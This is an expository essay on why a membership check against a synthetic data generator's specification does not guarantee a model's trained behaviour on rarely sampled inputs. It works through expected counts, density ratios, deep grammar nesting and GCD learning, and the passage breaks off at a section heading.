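# Inputs a data generator allows but almost never samples, and why a membership check does not vouch for a model's behaviour on them

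## What a membership check tests and what training covers

Some machine-learning models train only on synthetic examples from a *generator*, a program that makes random choices, builds an input from them and attaches the right answer, which it can usually work out because it built the input. A generator can produce sentences of a formal grammar, algebra problems with their solutions, or starting conditions for a simulated robot, in whatever quantity the developer's computing resources allow. A model trained this way is usually small, takes little compute to run and does one task well, but there is little reason to expect it to do well on other tasks.

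In *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*, Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017) wrote generators for seven styles of Captcha, the distorted words that websites used to tell people from bots, and trained one network per style. Each network read between 91.0% and 99.9% of the words in fresh images from its own generator, but the Wikipedia and Facebook networks read practically none of the real Captchas that the researchers collected from those sites. Even on generated images, changing the letter spacing by one pixel cut the Wikipedia network's accuracy from 93.6% to 65.2%, and adding faint noise cut it to 24.0%.

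An obvious safeguard is to keep the specialist away from inputs that its generator could not have produced. Because the generator is a known program, a developer can often identify these inputs exactly with a *membership check*. For a grammar, a parser looks for a *derivation*, a sequence of grammar rules that yields the string, and rejects the string if there is none. For a simulator with adjustable parameters, a range test compares each parameter with its minimum and maximum. The written rules behind the check (the grammar or the ranges) are the *specification*. If the check accepts the input, the specialist handles it; if not, the request goes to a larger model or a person. Not every generator permits this. The Captcha renderer of Le and colleagues, for example, can draw an image from a set of parameters but offers no way to compute how probable a given image is.

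A membership check establishes only that the generator could have produced the input, even if it would do so just once in ten billion draws. A user whose input passes the check will still tend to expect *trained behaviour*, meaning the performance the developer measured on fresh samples from the generator.

### Allowed, possible, and actually drawn

A data generator's specification allows a set of inputs. The *support* is the subset that the sampler, with all its filters and limits, emits with probability above zero. A single training run contains only a finite collection of inputs from the support. A membership check should test whether an input is in the support, but in practice it mostly tests whether the specification allows the input, because that is what a parser or a range test implements.

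The gap between the specification and the support can be wide, sometimes by design. In *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), researchers trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to decide whether a string belongs to a grammar. They trained the models on a million strings of at most 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500 to see whether the skill would extend to longer inputs. The length limit came from the sampler, so a parser for one of these grammars would accept a valid 400-symbol string that the sampler could never have produced.

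More often the gap is unintentional. Software engineers know it from property-based testing, which runs a program on many random inputs and checks that the results satisfy a stated property. *We've Got You Covered* (LaFontaine, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) discusses a generator that should produce every non-empty list of even numbers up to a certain length but produces only lists of exactly the maximum length. Everything it emits is valid, so nothing looks wrong. Testing frameworks such as QuickCheck can report how many outputs fail the precondition, but have no comparable report for valid inputs that are never generated. Sampling naively and filtering avoids the need for a handwritten generator, but it can discard most of the samples. LaFontaine and colleagues put the discarded share at roughly 95% for binary search trees with at least three elements. A filter can also silently remove programs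 that the specification allows, as happened with a generator for the robot language Karel.

A proof can close this first gap. *Polymorphic Coverage Types* (2023) describes a type system in which a generator passes the type check only if it can produce every value with the required structure. With that guarantee, the specification and the support are the same set, so a parser tests membership in the support. But the guarantee sets no minimum probability for any value, so it does not narrow the second gap, between the support and the training run.

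Default random choices make that second gap large. *Tuning Random Generators* (Tjoa, Garg and colleagues, 2025) starts with the most natural way to generate a list, which is to flip a fair coin at each step to decide whether to stop or add an element. Half of the resulting lists are empty, and half of the rest have length one. A list of twenty or more elements appears about once in a million draws, if the generator's size limit allows it. The paper's more realistic example generates small typed programs. Before tuning, 66% of the output was ill-typed and another 25% had the type "boolean", which left 9% for all other types. After Tjoa and colleagues tuned the weights of the random choices, no single type made up more than 0.5% of the output. A developer who trains a model on the untuned generator's output therefore gets very little variety, even with a million samples.

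### What a million samples miss

A *region* is a set of inputs that share some feature, for example all strings with twelve or more levels of nesting. Suppose the generator lands in a region with probability p. One sample misses the region with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

The approximation holds for small p, because the logarithm of 1 − p is then close to −p. The product np is the *expected count*, the average number of training samples that fall in the region. If the expected count is 3, there is a 5% chance that the run contains no samples from the region. The chance is 37% for an expected count of 1 and 99% for an expected count of 0.01.

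Three small generators show how quickly the expected count falls. Each supplies n = 1,000,000 training samples.

The first example is a grammar with a single symbol S, which becomes (S) with probability 0.3 and x otherwise. It produces x, (x), ((x)) and so on. A string has depth 12 or more if the first twelve choices are all (S), which has probability 0.3^12, or about 5.3 in ten million. In a million samples, the expected number of such strings is 0.53, and the expected number with depth 15 or more is 0.014. The grammar sets no limit on depth, so a parser accepts strings of depth 15 or 500 just as it accepts strings of depth 2. Drawing ten times as many samples would increase the depth they are likely to reach by only about two levels.

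The second generator draws ten parameters independently and uniformly, each from its own range, as a simulator might draw mass, friction and motor strength. Each parameter falls in the top tenth of its range about 100,000 times, so a developer who plots the parameters one at a time will find every range well covered. A range test accepts any combination of values within these ranges, but the generator rarely produces combinations with many parameters in their top tenth. Exactly five are in their top tenth in about 1,500 samples, exactly seven in about nine, and eight or more in fewer than one. All ten fall in the top tenth together with probability 10^−10, an expected count of 0.0001.

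Each input from the third generator has twenty independent features, with ten equally likely values per feature. A particular combination of values for two chosen features occurs about 10,000 times. For six chosen features, a particular combination occurs once on average, and for seven, it occurs 0.1 times on average.

| Region | Probability | Expected count in 1,000,000 | Chance that the run contains none |
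|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting of depth 12 or more | 5.3 × 10^−7 | 0.53 | 59% |
| Nesting of depth 15 or more | 1.4 × 10^−8 | 0.014 | 98.6% |
| One given parameter in its top tenth | 0.1 | 100,000 | practically 0 |
| All ten parameters in their top tenth | 10^−10 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| A given pair of feature values | 0.01 | 10,000 | practically 0 |
| A given six-way combination | 10^−6 | 1 | 37% |
| A given seven-way combination | 10^−7 | 0.1 | 90% |

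### Unseen inputs are normal

It would be a mistake to conclude that a model is in trouble whenever it meets an input that was absent from training. For most generators that describes nearly every input it will ever meet. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) uses a grammar with only three levels of branching, and the sentences of one tree shape alone number about 10^16. A million training sentences are a ten-billionth of that. *RELIC* (2025), a benchmark that asks language models whether a string belongs to a grammar, makes the same count for strings in general: with t symbols there are t^ℓ strings of length ℓ, so ten symbols and length twenty already give 10^20. (The bracket grammar above is an exception. It has one string per depth, and almost every fresh sample is a duplicate.)

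Fresh test inputs from the generator are new to specialist models, but the models often score well on them. Being unseen in training is therefore not enough to make a model fail on an input.

Checking whether a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex body that contains them all, is no better a test of whether a model is safe on that input. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that in more than about a hundred dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the hull with any realistic amount of data. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, the number of samples needed grows like 2^(d/2)/d, which is around eleven trillion at d = 100. The paper also reports that in 30 randomly chosen dimensions of a trained image network's internal representations, none of the test images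 in CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, fell inside the hull of the training images. Networks still do well on such data, so lying outside the hull is a poor predictor of error.

With the second and third generators, training also leaves gaps away from the extremes. In the ten-parameter simulator, the cube in the middle of the ranges, a tenth of each range wide, has probability 10^−10, the same as the extreme corner, so training is equally unlikely to include an input from it. A fresh input from the twenty-feature generator contains 77,520 seven-way combinations, about 90% of which never occurred in training. If the right answer depends on the features only one or two at a time, these missing combinations don't matter, because the model had 10,000 examples of every pair to learn from.

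So a low expected count is a warning only when the correct behaviour in a region can't be learned from the rest of the data. Suppose one specific combination of seven values flips the answer in the twenty-feature task. The run then had a 90% chance of containing no evidence of this exception. In the bracket grammar, a network may have learned to match brackets in general, or it may have learned a method that fails beyond depth 11, and training strings of depth 11 or less can't show which. In the simulator, the middle cube has neighbours on both sides in every parameter, but the corner has them on only one side, and its combination of a heavy body, high friction and strong motors may produce physics unlike anything in most of the data.

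*Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (2021) gives some direct evidence that thin sampling goes with unreliable answers. It measured how densely training samples surround a test input in a network's internal representation, and found this density a workable indicator of whether the prediction is reliable. The result covers only networks that compute piecewise linear functions. It still fits the argument here, because the indicator is the amount of nearby training data, and "nearby" depends on which inputs the network represents similarly.

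### What an overall error rate implies about one region

Developers usually report one number, the error rate on fresh samples. How much does it imply about a region R that has probability Q(R) under the generator? The overall error is a weighted average of the error inside the region and the error outside it:

overall error = Q(R) × error in R + (1 − Q(R)) × error outside R.

The second term cannot be negative. Dropping it and dividing by Q(R) gives

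error in R ≤ overall error / Q(R).

If a model's overall error is 0.1%, its error on a region that makes up half of the samples is at most 0.1% / 50% = 0.2%. For a region with probability 0.01%, the same calculation gives a limit of 1,000%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The model could be wrong on every input in that region, and those errors would account for only a tenth of the reported 0.1%.

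The generator is expected to sample the region in this example 100 times in a run of a million. Even so, the overall error rate doesn't rule out complete failure there, or in any other region that is no more probable than that rate. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to every region that the training data covers. The model may still do well in this one, since a hundred examples may be plenty.

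Lowering the overall error rate is an impractical way to get assurance about very rare regions. For example, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% on strings of depth 12 or more in the bracket grammar would require an overall error rate below about 5 in 100 million. By the usual rule of thumb, m trials without an error support, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 3/m, so a developer would have to run about 56 million fresh samples without a mistake. Thirty strings drawn directly from the region, all answered correctly, would support the same conclusion about the region. Drawing them is usually easy because the generator is a known program, and the checks that improve on membership rely on this.

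### Density ratios

The inequality has a more general form, which covers users who merely favour some inputs over others. Write Q(x) for the probability of input x under the generator and P(x) for its probability among the inputs that users send. The model's error among users is the sum of P(x) × error(x) over all inputs, and since P(x) = Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x),

error under P ≤ (largest value of P(x)/Q(x)) × error under Q.

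The quotient P(x)/Q(x) is the *density ratio*. If users send only inputs from region R, in the same relative proportions as the generator, the ratio is 1/Q(R) everywhere in R, which gives the region inequality again. A *density shift* changes how often inputs occur without changing which inputs are possible. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) also distinguishes generalization under density shifts from generalization to inputs outside the support. A membership check detects inputs outside the support but cannot detect a density shift.

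Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) give the most direct theory of this situation in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*. They study a binary classifier that is trained on a synthetic distribution Q and then applied to a real distribution P, with the same rule assigning labels in both. They show that if the density ratio is bounded, the classifier's excess error on real data (its error above the best achievable) shrinks with the number of synthetic samples at the same rate as its excess error on synthetic data.

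"At the same rate" leaves out a constant that can be very large for rare regions. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's predicted label probabilities are from the true ones, and shows that the average divergence under P is at most the maximum density ratio times the average under Q. It then bounds the excess error by the square root of twice the divergence, so the error bound grows with the square root of the ratio. If users send only inputs from a region of probability 0.01% under Q, the ratio is 10,000 and the bound on excess error grows by a factor of 100. Part of the divergence bound falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so offsetting a ratio of 10,000 in that part would take a hundred million times as many samples. The other part reflects what even the best model in the class gets wrong, and more data does not reduce it. These are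 upper bounds, and a real model may do far better, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

Odunlami and colleagues also prove a slower transfer when the ratio is unbounded but some power of it above the first has a finite average under Q. In the bracket grammar, for example, if users nest with probability 0.5 at each step where the generator used 0.3, the ratio grows by a factor of 5/3 with every level and has no maximum. Its square still has a finite average because very deep strings are rare among users too, and the theorem's bound then shrinks with half the exponent. Mildly different habits are therefore tolerable on average. But if a user concentrates on a rare region by sending only strings of depth 12 or more, the ratio is bounded at about 1.9 million, which makes the theorem's bound useless in practice.

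The negative half of the paper concerns real inputs to which the generator assigns zero probability. If the class of models is flexible enough, it contains a model that is nearly optimal on synthetic data and nearly as bad as possible on these inputs, and no amount of synthetic data can reveal the failure. For discrete inputs such as strings, a correct check that inputs lie in the generator's support rules out this case, but it does not limit the density ratio. With a finite number of samples, the negative argument also applies inside the support. A model that is wrong on every string of depth 15 or more agrees perfectly with the training data in 98.6% of runs of a million samples.

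Odunlami and colleagues note that such a model can exist without training ever finding it. They built an image classifier with an error of at most 0.5% on synthetic pictures and 99.25% on real ones, but only by deliberately training it on real pictures with inverted labels. When they trained 90 ordinary networks on synthetic pictures alone, the errors on synthetic and real pictures rose and fell together, with a squared correlation of up to 0.92 depending on the image generator. They leave open why the typical case is so much better than the worst one. In a smaller experiment, the real data lay on a ring and the synthetic data on a disc that covered it, so every real point was inside the support. Networks trained on either kind of data improved at similar speeds, but at small sample sizes the results of synthetic training varied much more from run to run. The researchers attribute this to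 some runs placing very few points on the ring by chance. They advise generating far more synthetic samples than one would collect real ones, and validating on real data.

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar division by a different argument. If the generator gives every possible input a probability above zero, and the unknown rule is one of finitely many candidates, then some finite number of samples is enough to reach any desired accuracy, whatever inputs users send. This works because any two candidates disagree on some input, and the generator eventually produces such an input. If some inputs have zero probability, learning can fail however large the sample. Even when every input has a probability above zero, the number of samples needed can be very large. If two candidates differ only on strings of depth 15 or more, it takes about 209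 million samples to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one string on which they differ.

### When the support is everything

With continuous inputs, a correct membership check can end up accepting every input. Many generators draw some quantity from a Gaussian distribution, which gives every interval of the real line a probability above zero, so the support is the whole space.

Le and colleagues included a toy problem of this kind to explain their Captcha results. They trained a network on points scattered in a Gaussian cloud around the origin of a plane, then tested it on clouds centred 0, 5 and 8 units away. The estimates they derived from the network's output got worse with distance. With their settings, half of the test inputs from the farthest cloud have a first coordinate above 8, but a million training samples would include only about two such points. Nearly 2,000 of those samples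 would have a first coordinate above 5, the equivalent threshold for the middle cloud. All three clouds have the same support as the training data, so a membership check would pass every point in them.

A developer can cut the Gaussian off, say at four standard deviations, and reject any input beyond that point. But the specification does not include a cutoff, so the developer has to decide how rare an input can be before the model should stop answering. That is a judgement about density, which the membership check was supposed to make unnecessary.

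## Rare and deep sentences from a known grammar

A probabilistic grammar assigns a probability to every sentence it can generate, so researchers can test how a trained model's behaviour changes from sentences the grammar produces often to those it almost never produces.

### How a grammar assigns probabilities

A *probabilistic context-free grammar* is a list of rules for replacing symbols. Each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one symbol add up to 1. The generator begins with a start symbol and keeps replacing symbols until only words, letters or brackets are left. It makes each choice independently, so the probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of the rules used in it.

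Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, use a bracket grammar that makes a convenient example:

S → (C) with probability 0.7, or S S with probability 0.3

C → (C) with probability 0.8, or a with probability 0.2

The first rule for S produces one bracketed group, and the second puts two sentences side by side. The string (a) has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and ((a)) has probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.112.

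The string (a)(a)(a) has two derivations, because the generator can split off either the first group or the last one before it splits the remaining pair. Each derivation has probability 0.3² × 0.14³, or about 0.00025, and the string's probability is their sum, about 0.0005. Long strings can have far too many derivations to list, but the *inside algorithm* computes the sum without listing them. It fills in a table with the probability that each symbol of the grammar produces exactly each stretch of the string, starting with single words and combining short stretches into longer ones. The entry for the start symbol and the whole string is the string's probability.

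Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, point out that the procedure for calculating a sentence's probability under a grammar becomes a recognizer if "or" and "and" replace the sums and products. The resulting membership check determines only whether a derivation exists, not how probable the sentence is.

Sentence probabilities are usually very uneven, because each is a product of the probabilities of uneven choices, and multiplying them increases the unevenness. In the bracket grammar, the ten strings that consist of a single group nested at most ten deep, starting with (a), make up 62% of the generator's output. The 100,000 strings of five groups, each nested at most ten deep, together make up about 1.1%. In a million sentences, the expected counts of these 100,000 strings average about 0.1, but they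 range from about 6 for (a)(a)(a)(a)(a) to about 0.0003 for five groups each nested ten deep.

Much larger grammars are uneven too. In *Transparency at the Source* (2023), Jumelet and Zuidema derived a grammar with 2.5 million rules from half a million parsed sentences from books. The sentences it generated tended to be shorter than the originals. They kept only those of 6 to 25 words, so a parser would again accept sentences that the training data could not contain. They trained several small language models on 7.5 million of the generated sentences. Because they knew the grammar, they could compute the lowest perplexity any model could reach. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word. The lowest achievable value was 183.1, and a small model of the GPT-2 type reached 192.8.

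That is within about 5% of perfect. But perplexity is an average, and the common sentences dominate it.

### Rare sequences get too little probability

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, examined models' errors on individual sequences, not just their average performance. They needed a language that resembled English but had exactly known probabilities, so they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and used that model to define the language. Any sequence it generated counted as a sentence, and its output probabilities were the true ones. They then trained new models on a million generated sequences and tested them on 500,000 others. For each test sequence, they compared the logarithm of the new model's probability with the logarithm of the true one.

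The new models gave most test sequences too little probability, and the shortfall grew as sequences got rarer. Some shortfall was inevitable, because when test sequences come from the true distribution, the average gap in log-probability is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is above zero for every imperfect model. The growth with rarity is more informative. Rare sequences also tend to be long, and small errors per word add up, but LeBrun and colleagues found that the errors on long sequences were larger than this accumulation would produce.

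After about five passes through the data, a medium-sized GPT-2 model estimated the probabilities of its training sequences almost perfectly, however rare they were. On unseen sequences, it remained less accurate for rare ones than for common ones throughout training.

If a model gives too little probability to proper sequences, it must give too much to something else. LeBrun and colleagues did not find the excess among common sequences, so they damaged the test sequences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing words at random, up to 30 times each, and scored the results. The model gave the badly damaged strings too much probability, even when they were no rarer under the true distribution than intact sequences that it underestimated.

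Repeating the training with 30 million fresh sequences reduced the underestimation at first, but the improvement then levelled off, and the rarest sequences were still underestimated the most. Transformers reduced it more efficiently than LSTMs, an older type of network. Starting from GPT-2 models pretrained on a large amount of text did not remove it either. The underestimation was worse for languages that concentrate their probability on fewer sequences, which is a concern for anyone who uses a generator with default random choices.

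LeBrun and colleagues show that a model can fit well on average while systematically distorting the probabilities of rare sequences, and that thirty times as much data does not necessarily fix this. Their study is limited evidence about a specialist model behind a membership check. The artificial language has no grammar, and the network that defines it gives every string of words some probability, so even the damaged strings are in its support and a check would accept them. The study also measures probability estimates, and a model can underestimate how likely a sentence is and still parse it correctly.

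### Why unseen sentences often come out right

The grammar in *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* has only 432 rules, but it allows about 10^16 sentences of a single tree shape. Each of its three levels has eight symbols, and each symbol can become one of 2 pairs or one of 16 triples of symbols from the level below. During training, the generator chose between a pair and a triple with equal probability at every branching. The model read all but the last word of a sentence and had to predict the last word.

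The test used only sentences in which every symbol becomes a triple. The grammar must choose a triple 13 times in a row to produce one, so only one training sentence in 8,192 has this shape. The test sentences were all new. Transformers with six or twelve layers ended up predicting the last word about as well as an ideal predictor that knows the grammar.

The size of the training run suggests that the test shape appeared many times, although the study calls it practically unseen. Training used 128 new sentences per step, and the final checkpoint came after about 2.1 million steps. That makes 268 million sentences, of which roughly 33,000 had the test shape. The individual test sentences were new but came from a well-sampled region. The rules were sampled even more often. Even a triple rule at the top level, where each sentence uses just one rule, appears in one sentence out of 256, or about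 a million times in the whole run.

A shorter training run would have given a different result. After about 2 million sentences, the model still relied mostly on the last few words and ignored most of the sentence's structure. After 34 million it used the lower two levels of the grammar, and after 268 million it used all three.

Networks can manage this because they do not have to learn sentences one at a time. Parley and colleagues describe how the rules can emerge from counts of neighbouring words. They study a related task in which the model reads a sentence and names the symbol at the top of its tree. Their algorithm works from the bottom up:

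1. For every pair of neighbouring words, measure how the presence of that pair changes the odds of each top symbol. Pairs that straddle the boundary between two groups barely change them, so the algorithm discards pairs with a weak signal.
2. Cluster the remaining pairs. Two pairs that come from the same parent symbol shift the odds in the same direction, because in a context-free grammar the rest of the sentence depends only on the parent. Each cluster therefore stands for one parent.
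3. Do the same for triples, after subtracting the signal that comes from pairs inside them.
4. Use the inferred rules to replace words with their possible parents, and repeat the procedure one level up.

Once the algorithm has recovered the rules, it can parse any sentence built from them. The number of training sentences it needs grows in proportion to

(p₂²/2)^(1−L) × v × m₃ × m₂^(L−1),

where L is the number of levels, v the number of symbols per level, m₂ and m₃ the numbers of pair and triple rules per symbol, and p₂ the probability of choosing a pair. The number of possible sentences does not appear. For the grammar with 432 rules the expression comes to about 33,000, against 10^16 sentences of one shape. It gives only the order of growth, leaves out a constant factor, and applies to naming the top symbol, so the long training run for last-word prediction does not contradict it.

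Parley and colleagues prove that the algorithm works for large vocabularies. The conjecture that neural networks learn in a similar way has good support. When the researchers varied the vocabulary, the amount of data that convolutional networks and transformers needed grew as the formula predicts.

In the study of last-word prediction, simple classifiers trained on the transformer's internal activity could identify the hidden symbols of the tree. The symbol nearest the top became identifiable around the middle layer, and later layers refined the prediction of the last word. This resembles the *inside–outside algorithm*, which first computes the inside table from the words upward and then works back down, using the rest of the sentence to determine what a missing word can be.

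### What has to be true of the grammar

This account explains success on sentences with an expected count near zero, but only under certain conditions. The first is that every rule occurs often. Both studies give all pair rules the same probability, and all triple rules likewise, so neither grammar contains a rule thousands of times rarer than the others. The argument behind the formula compares the signal from a group of words with random noise in the counts, and it implies that a rule used a tenth as often takes about ten times as much data to learn. A rule with an expected count of 0.1 in the training run would probably never appear there. Because the generator draws the rules of these grammars at random, the other 431 would give almost no hint of which parent the missing group belongs to. A sentence that uses the group would still parse and would otherwise look ordinary.

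Training also puts little pressure on a model to get such a rule right. Schulz and colleagues prove that a language model's divergence from a grammar splits into contributions from the grammar's parts. If the model treats a part the same way wherever it occurs, that part's contribution is weighted by the probability that it occurs. A rare part therefore barely affects the training score, just as a rare region barely affects the overall error rate.

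For a model to learn the rules, they must also affect the local statistics. Parley and colleagues cite earlier work in which the designers of a grammar chose its rules so that groups of words carried no information about the answer. This made learning practically impossible, although every rule was as frequent as before.

Finally, the theory needs bounded depth. In the grammars of both studies, every branch ends at the same level, no rule can apply inside its own result, and each level has its own rules. Parley and colleagues name recursive rules as a question for later work. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026), which works out what transformers can represent, also excludes recursive grammars, because people rarely nest sentences deeply. That is a fair assumption about people, but a parser for a recursive grammar is not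 limited to shallow nesting, and a user may paste in a deeply nested formula that another program wrote.

Even bounded grammars can require more layers than one might expect. Three-layer transformers never reached the best possible score on the three-level grammar with varying tree shapes, even in runs of about ten million steps with wider layers. Three layers were enough when every sentence had the same shape.

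### Depth against length

With a recursive grammar, training data can contain many examples of every rule without showing how the rules combine, which does not happen with the bounded grammars. In the bracket grammar, C → (C) is the most used of the four rules. An average sentence applies it seven times, so a million sentences contain about seven million examples.

Schulz and colleagues trained a small transformer on this grammar until it fitted the distribution closely, then gave it sentence beginnings that the generator seldom produces. Some repeated (a), which made them longer but no deeper, and others nested brackets inside one another. The correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in every case. The model's error stayed low on the flat beginnings regardless of length, but on the nested ones it rose with depth, reaching about 0.16 to 0.17 at depth 200. Putting another string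 before the nested part made almost no difference, even when that string was ungrammatical.

Rarity does not explain this, because the model did well on the flat beginnings, which are much rarer. A sentence opens with 30 brackets about once in 650 draws, and with ten plain groups, which also take 30 symbols, about once in a billion. The flat strings were almost certainly not in the model's training data, so the probability of a whole string is a poor guide to whether a model can handle it. These strings are rare because they repeat an ordinary piece many times, and the model can treat each new piece like the last.

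It's harder to say why depth hurts here, since this task doesn't require counting brackets. After an opening bracket, at any depth, the next symbol is another opening bracket with probability 0.8 and an "a" with probability 0.2, so a method that looked only at the last symbol would be exactly right. The network must have learned something more complicated that gives nearly the same answers at the depths that are common in training. The deepest tests were far beyond those depths. A complete sentence nested 200 deep has 401 symbols, while the model's window holds 256, and the generator opens 200 brackets in a row about five times in 10^20 draws. Schulz and colleagues leave the question open, but they suspect that a two-layer transformer could represent the grammar correctly up to a very high depth and that training fails to find the right weights.

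In tasks where brackets do have to match, depth could make the task harder for a more mechanical reason. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a recipe for building a transformer by hand that checks nested brackets. The network finds the innermost matching pairs, cancels them, and repeats this step once for every level of nesting. A longer flat string adds no steps, because the network processes all positions at once. A deeper string needs more steps, which must be built into the network in advance. Other constructions handle unlimited depth, so the recipe shows a plausible difficulty but not a hard limit.

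In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026), a small transformer trained on short expressions was right on every flat input of 1,000 symbols but wrong on every test of ((id)), which has five. The study describes only depths 0 and 1 as within the training distribution, so ((id)) may have been missing from the support, in which case a correct membership check would have caught it, though a parser for the grammar would not. Adding deeper examples to the training data extended the model's reach to depth 7, but the model could then no longer handle long inputs. The study found the same trade-off in a different kind of network and attributes it to the training procedure, which used inputs of at most 12 symbols. Sampling more from a neglected region can therefore fix that region and damage another, so a developer who reweights a generator needs to test both.

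### Larger models on deep inputs

A developer might send deep inputs to a large general-purpose model instead of the specialist. Such models have not trained on the generator's output, so expected counts can't be used to predict how well they handle these inputs, and the developer would have to test them. Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 Instant on arithmetic. It solved all five long chains of shallow expressions, but only two of five expressions nested seven deep. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, solved all ten problems. Ten problems are too few to support much of a conclusion.

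In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) ran a far larger test on eight reasoning models. Each of the 2,400 problems gives a list of facts and if-then rules and asks whether a statement follows from them. The longest chain of rules in a problem ranges from 0 to 22 steps. No rule is recursive and there are no dead ends, so a model only has to keep following the chain. Half of the statements follow, so guessing scores 50%.

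All eight models were nearly perfect on short chains, and most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, staying accurate up to depth 16 and falling to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 came second and was near chance at depth 22. As the chains got longer, many models increasingly answered that the statement did not follow, so they were often right by default. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements but named the missing fact for only 34 of them. The researchers capped answer length and note that a higher cap might have raised the scores. Stronger models have also come out since.

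In these problems a deeper chain also means a longer text, up to 62,000 tokens (word fragments) at depth 22. To separate the two, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four models with downloadable weights questions of different depths about the same text. With the text fixed at about 2,600 tokens, average accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10. Longer texts also lowered accuracy, from 99.1% at 133 tokens to 85.5% at 2,600 on questions of depth 0. In the statistical analysis, depth and length had effects of comparable size. The description "depth, not length" therefore fits the small transformer on the bracket grammar, but not language models in general.

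Another way to use a large model is to put the grammar in the prompt. Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, gave models an invented programming language with meaningless keywords and asked them to turn instructions into programs for a simulated robot. At a maximum nesting depth of 10, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced a program with the intended structure in 39.5% of cases, and GPT-5.2 did so in 10%. The researchers varied the depth only for Mimo-V2-flash. At depth 2, 42% of its programs were grammatical and 39% had the intended structure, compared with 10% and 0.5% at depth 20. A parser checking the output would therefore have passed mostly correct programs at depth 2, but about 19 out of every 20 programs it passed at depth 20 would have been wrong.

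*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) also lists deep recursion among the main causes of failure. It finds that the better models can explain the rules of a formal language but then make mistakes when applying them step by step. Ordinary programs do not have this weakness. Al-Negheimish and colleagues confirmed their answers with a standard interpreter for the logic language Prolog, which took half a second on the largest problem. Where a known grammar or set of rules determines the answer and such a program exists, it is better to send deep inputs to that program than to a larger model.

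## Same allowed inputs, different sampling weights: greatest common divisors and short programs

When a model fails on deeply nested sentences, the cause may be that they are rare or that they are harder to process. Rarity and difficulty often go together, as they do when comparing two four-digit numbers, a task in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a study of how transformers learn arithmetic. Pairs that share their leading digits are the hard ones, and a generator that draws both numbers uniformly seldom produces them. Only one pair in 900 agrees in the first three digits.

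A density shift can separate the two explanations. The experimenter trains the same network twice, on two generators that allow the same inputs but sample them with different weights, and gives both versions the same test. If one version succeeds where the other fails, the test inputs were not too hard for the network.

If both versions fail, the inputs may be too hard, or neither set of weights may suit them. An improvement shows that the weights mattered, but it does not show which region was responsible. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising the weight of one region lowers the weight of others.

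### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. For 160 and 120 it is 40. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers to compute it for numbers up to a million. The transformers receive each number as a string of digits in a chosen base, such as 10 or 30. There are 10^12 possible pairs, so almost every test pair is new to them.

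In the basic version, the generator draws both numbers uniformly, so most pairs have a small GCD. The probability that two random numbers have GCD k is about 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for a GCD of 1, 6.8% for 3 and 0.0065% for 97. Charton therefore measured each network's accuracy on fresh uniform pairs and also tested it on about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. On this second test, Charton counted how many of the GCDs the network got right.

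The same network scored very differently on the two tests. In base 30, it was 94.7% accurate on uniform pairs but got only 27 of the 100 GCDs right. The best base was 420, with 96.8% accuracy and 38 GCDs. The base-30 network could be wrong on all pairs with a GCD of 7 and still score almost 95%, because those pairs make up only 1.2% of uniform pairs.

A network gave the same output for practically all pairs with the same GCD, even when that output was wrong. Early in training, it was right only if the GCD had no prime factors other than those of the base. For any other GCD, it output the largest GCD it had learned that divides the correct one. In base 10, it output 5 when the GCD was 15, 2 when it was 14 and 1 when it was 7.

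This happens because the last digits of a number in base 10 show whether it is divisible by 2, 4, 5 or 25, but not whether it is divisible by 3 or 7. A network that looks only at the last digits can't distinguish a GCD of 1 from a GCD of 3, 7 or 9. For pairs that share neither a factor of 2 nor a factor of 5, its best guess is always 1, which is right 84% of the time. Every wrong answer is still a common divisor, so a user who only checks that it divides both numbers will not notice the mistake.

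The networks failed even on GCDs that were common in training. About 20,000 of every 300,000 training pairs have a GCD of 3, yet the base-10 networks never learned that value from uniform pairs. In one run with base 1000, the network trained on about 3.8 million such pairs before it started to get them right, and its accuracy on them then rose from 0.2% to 93% within about 100,000 further examples. Larger networks did not help either. In base 30, a network with fewer than 300,000 parameters and one with 714 million both scored between 93% and 94% on uniform pairs.

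### Sampling small numbers more often

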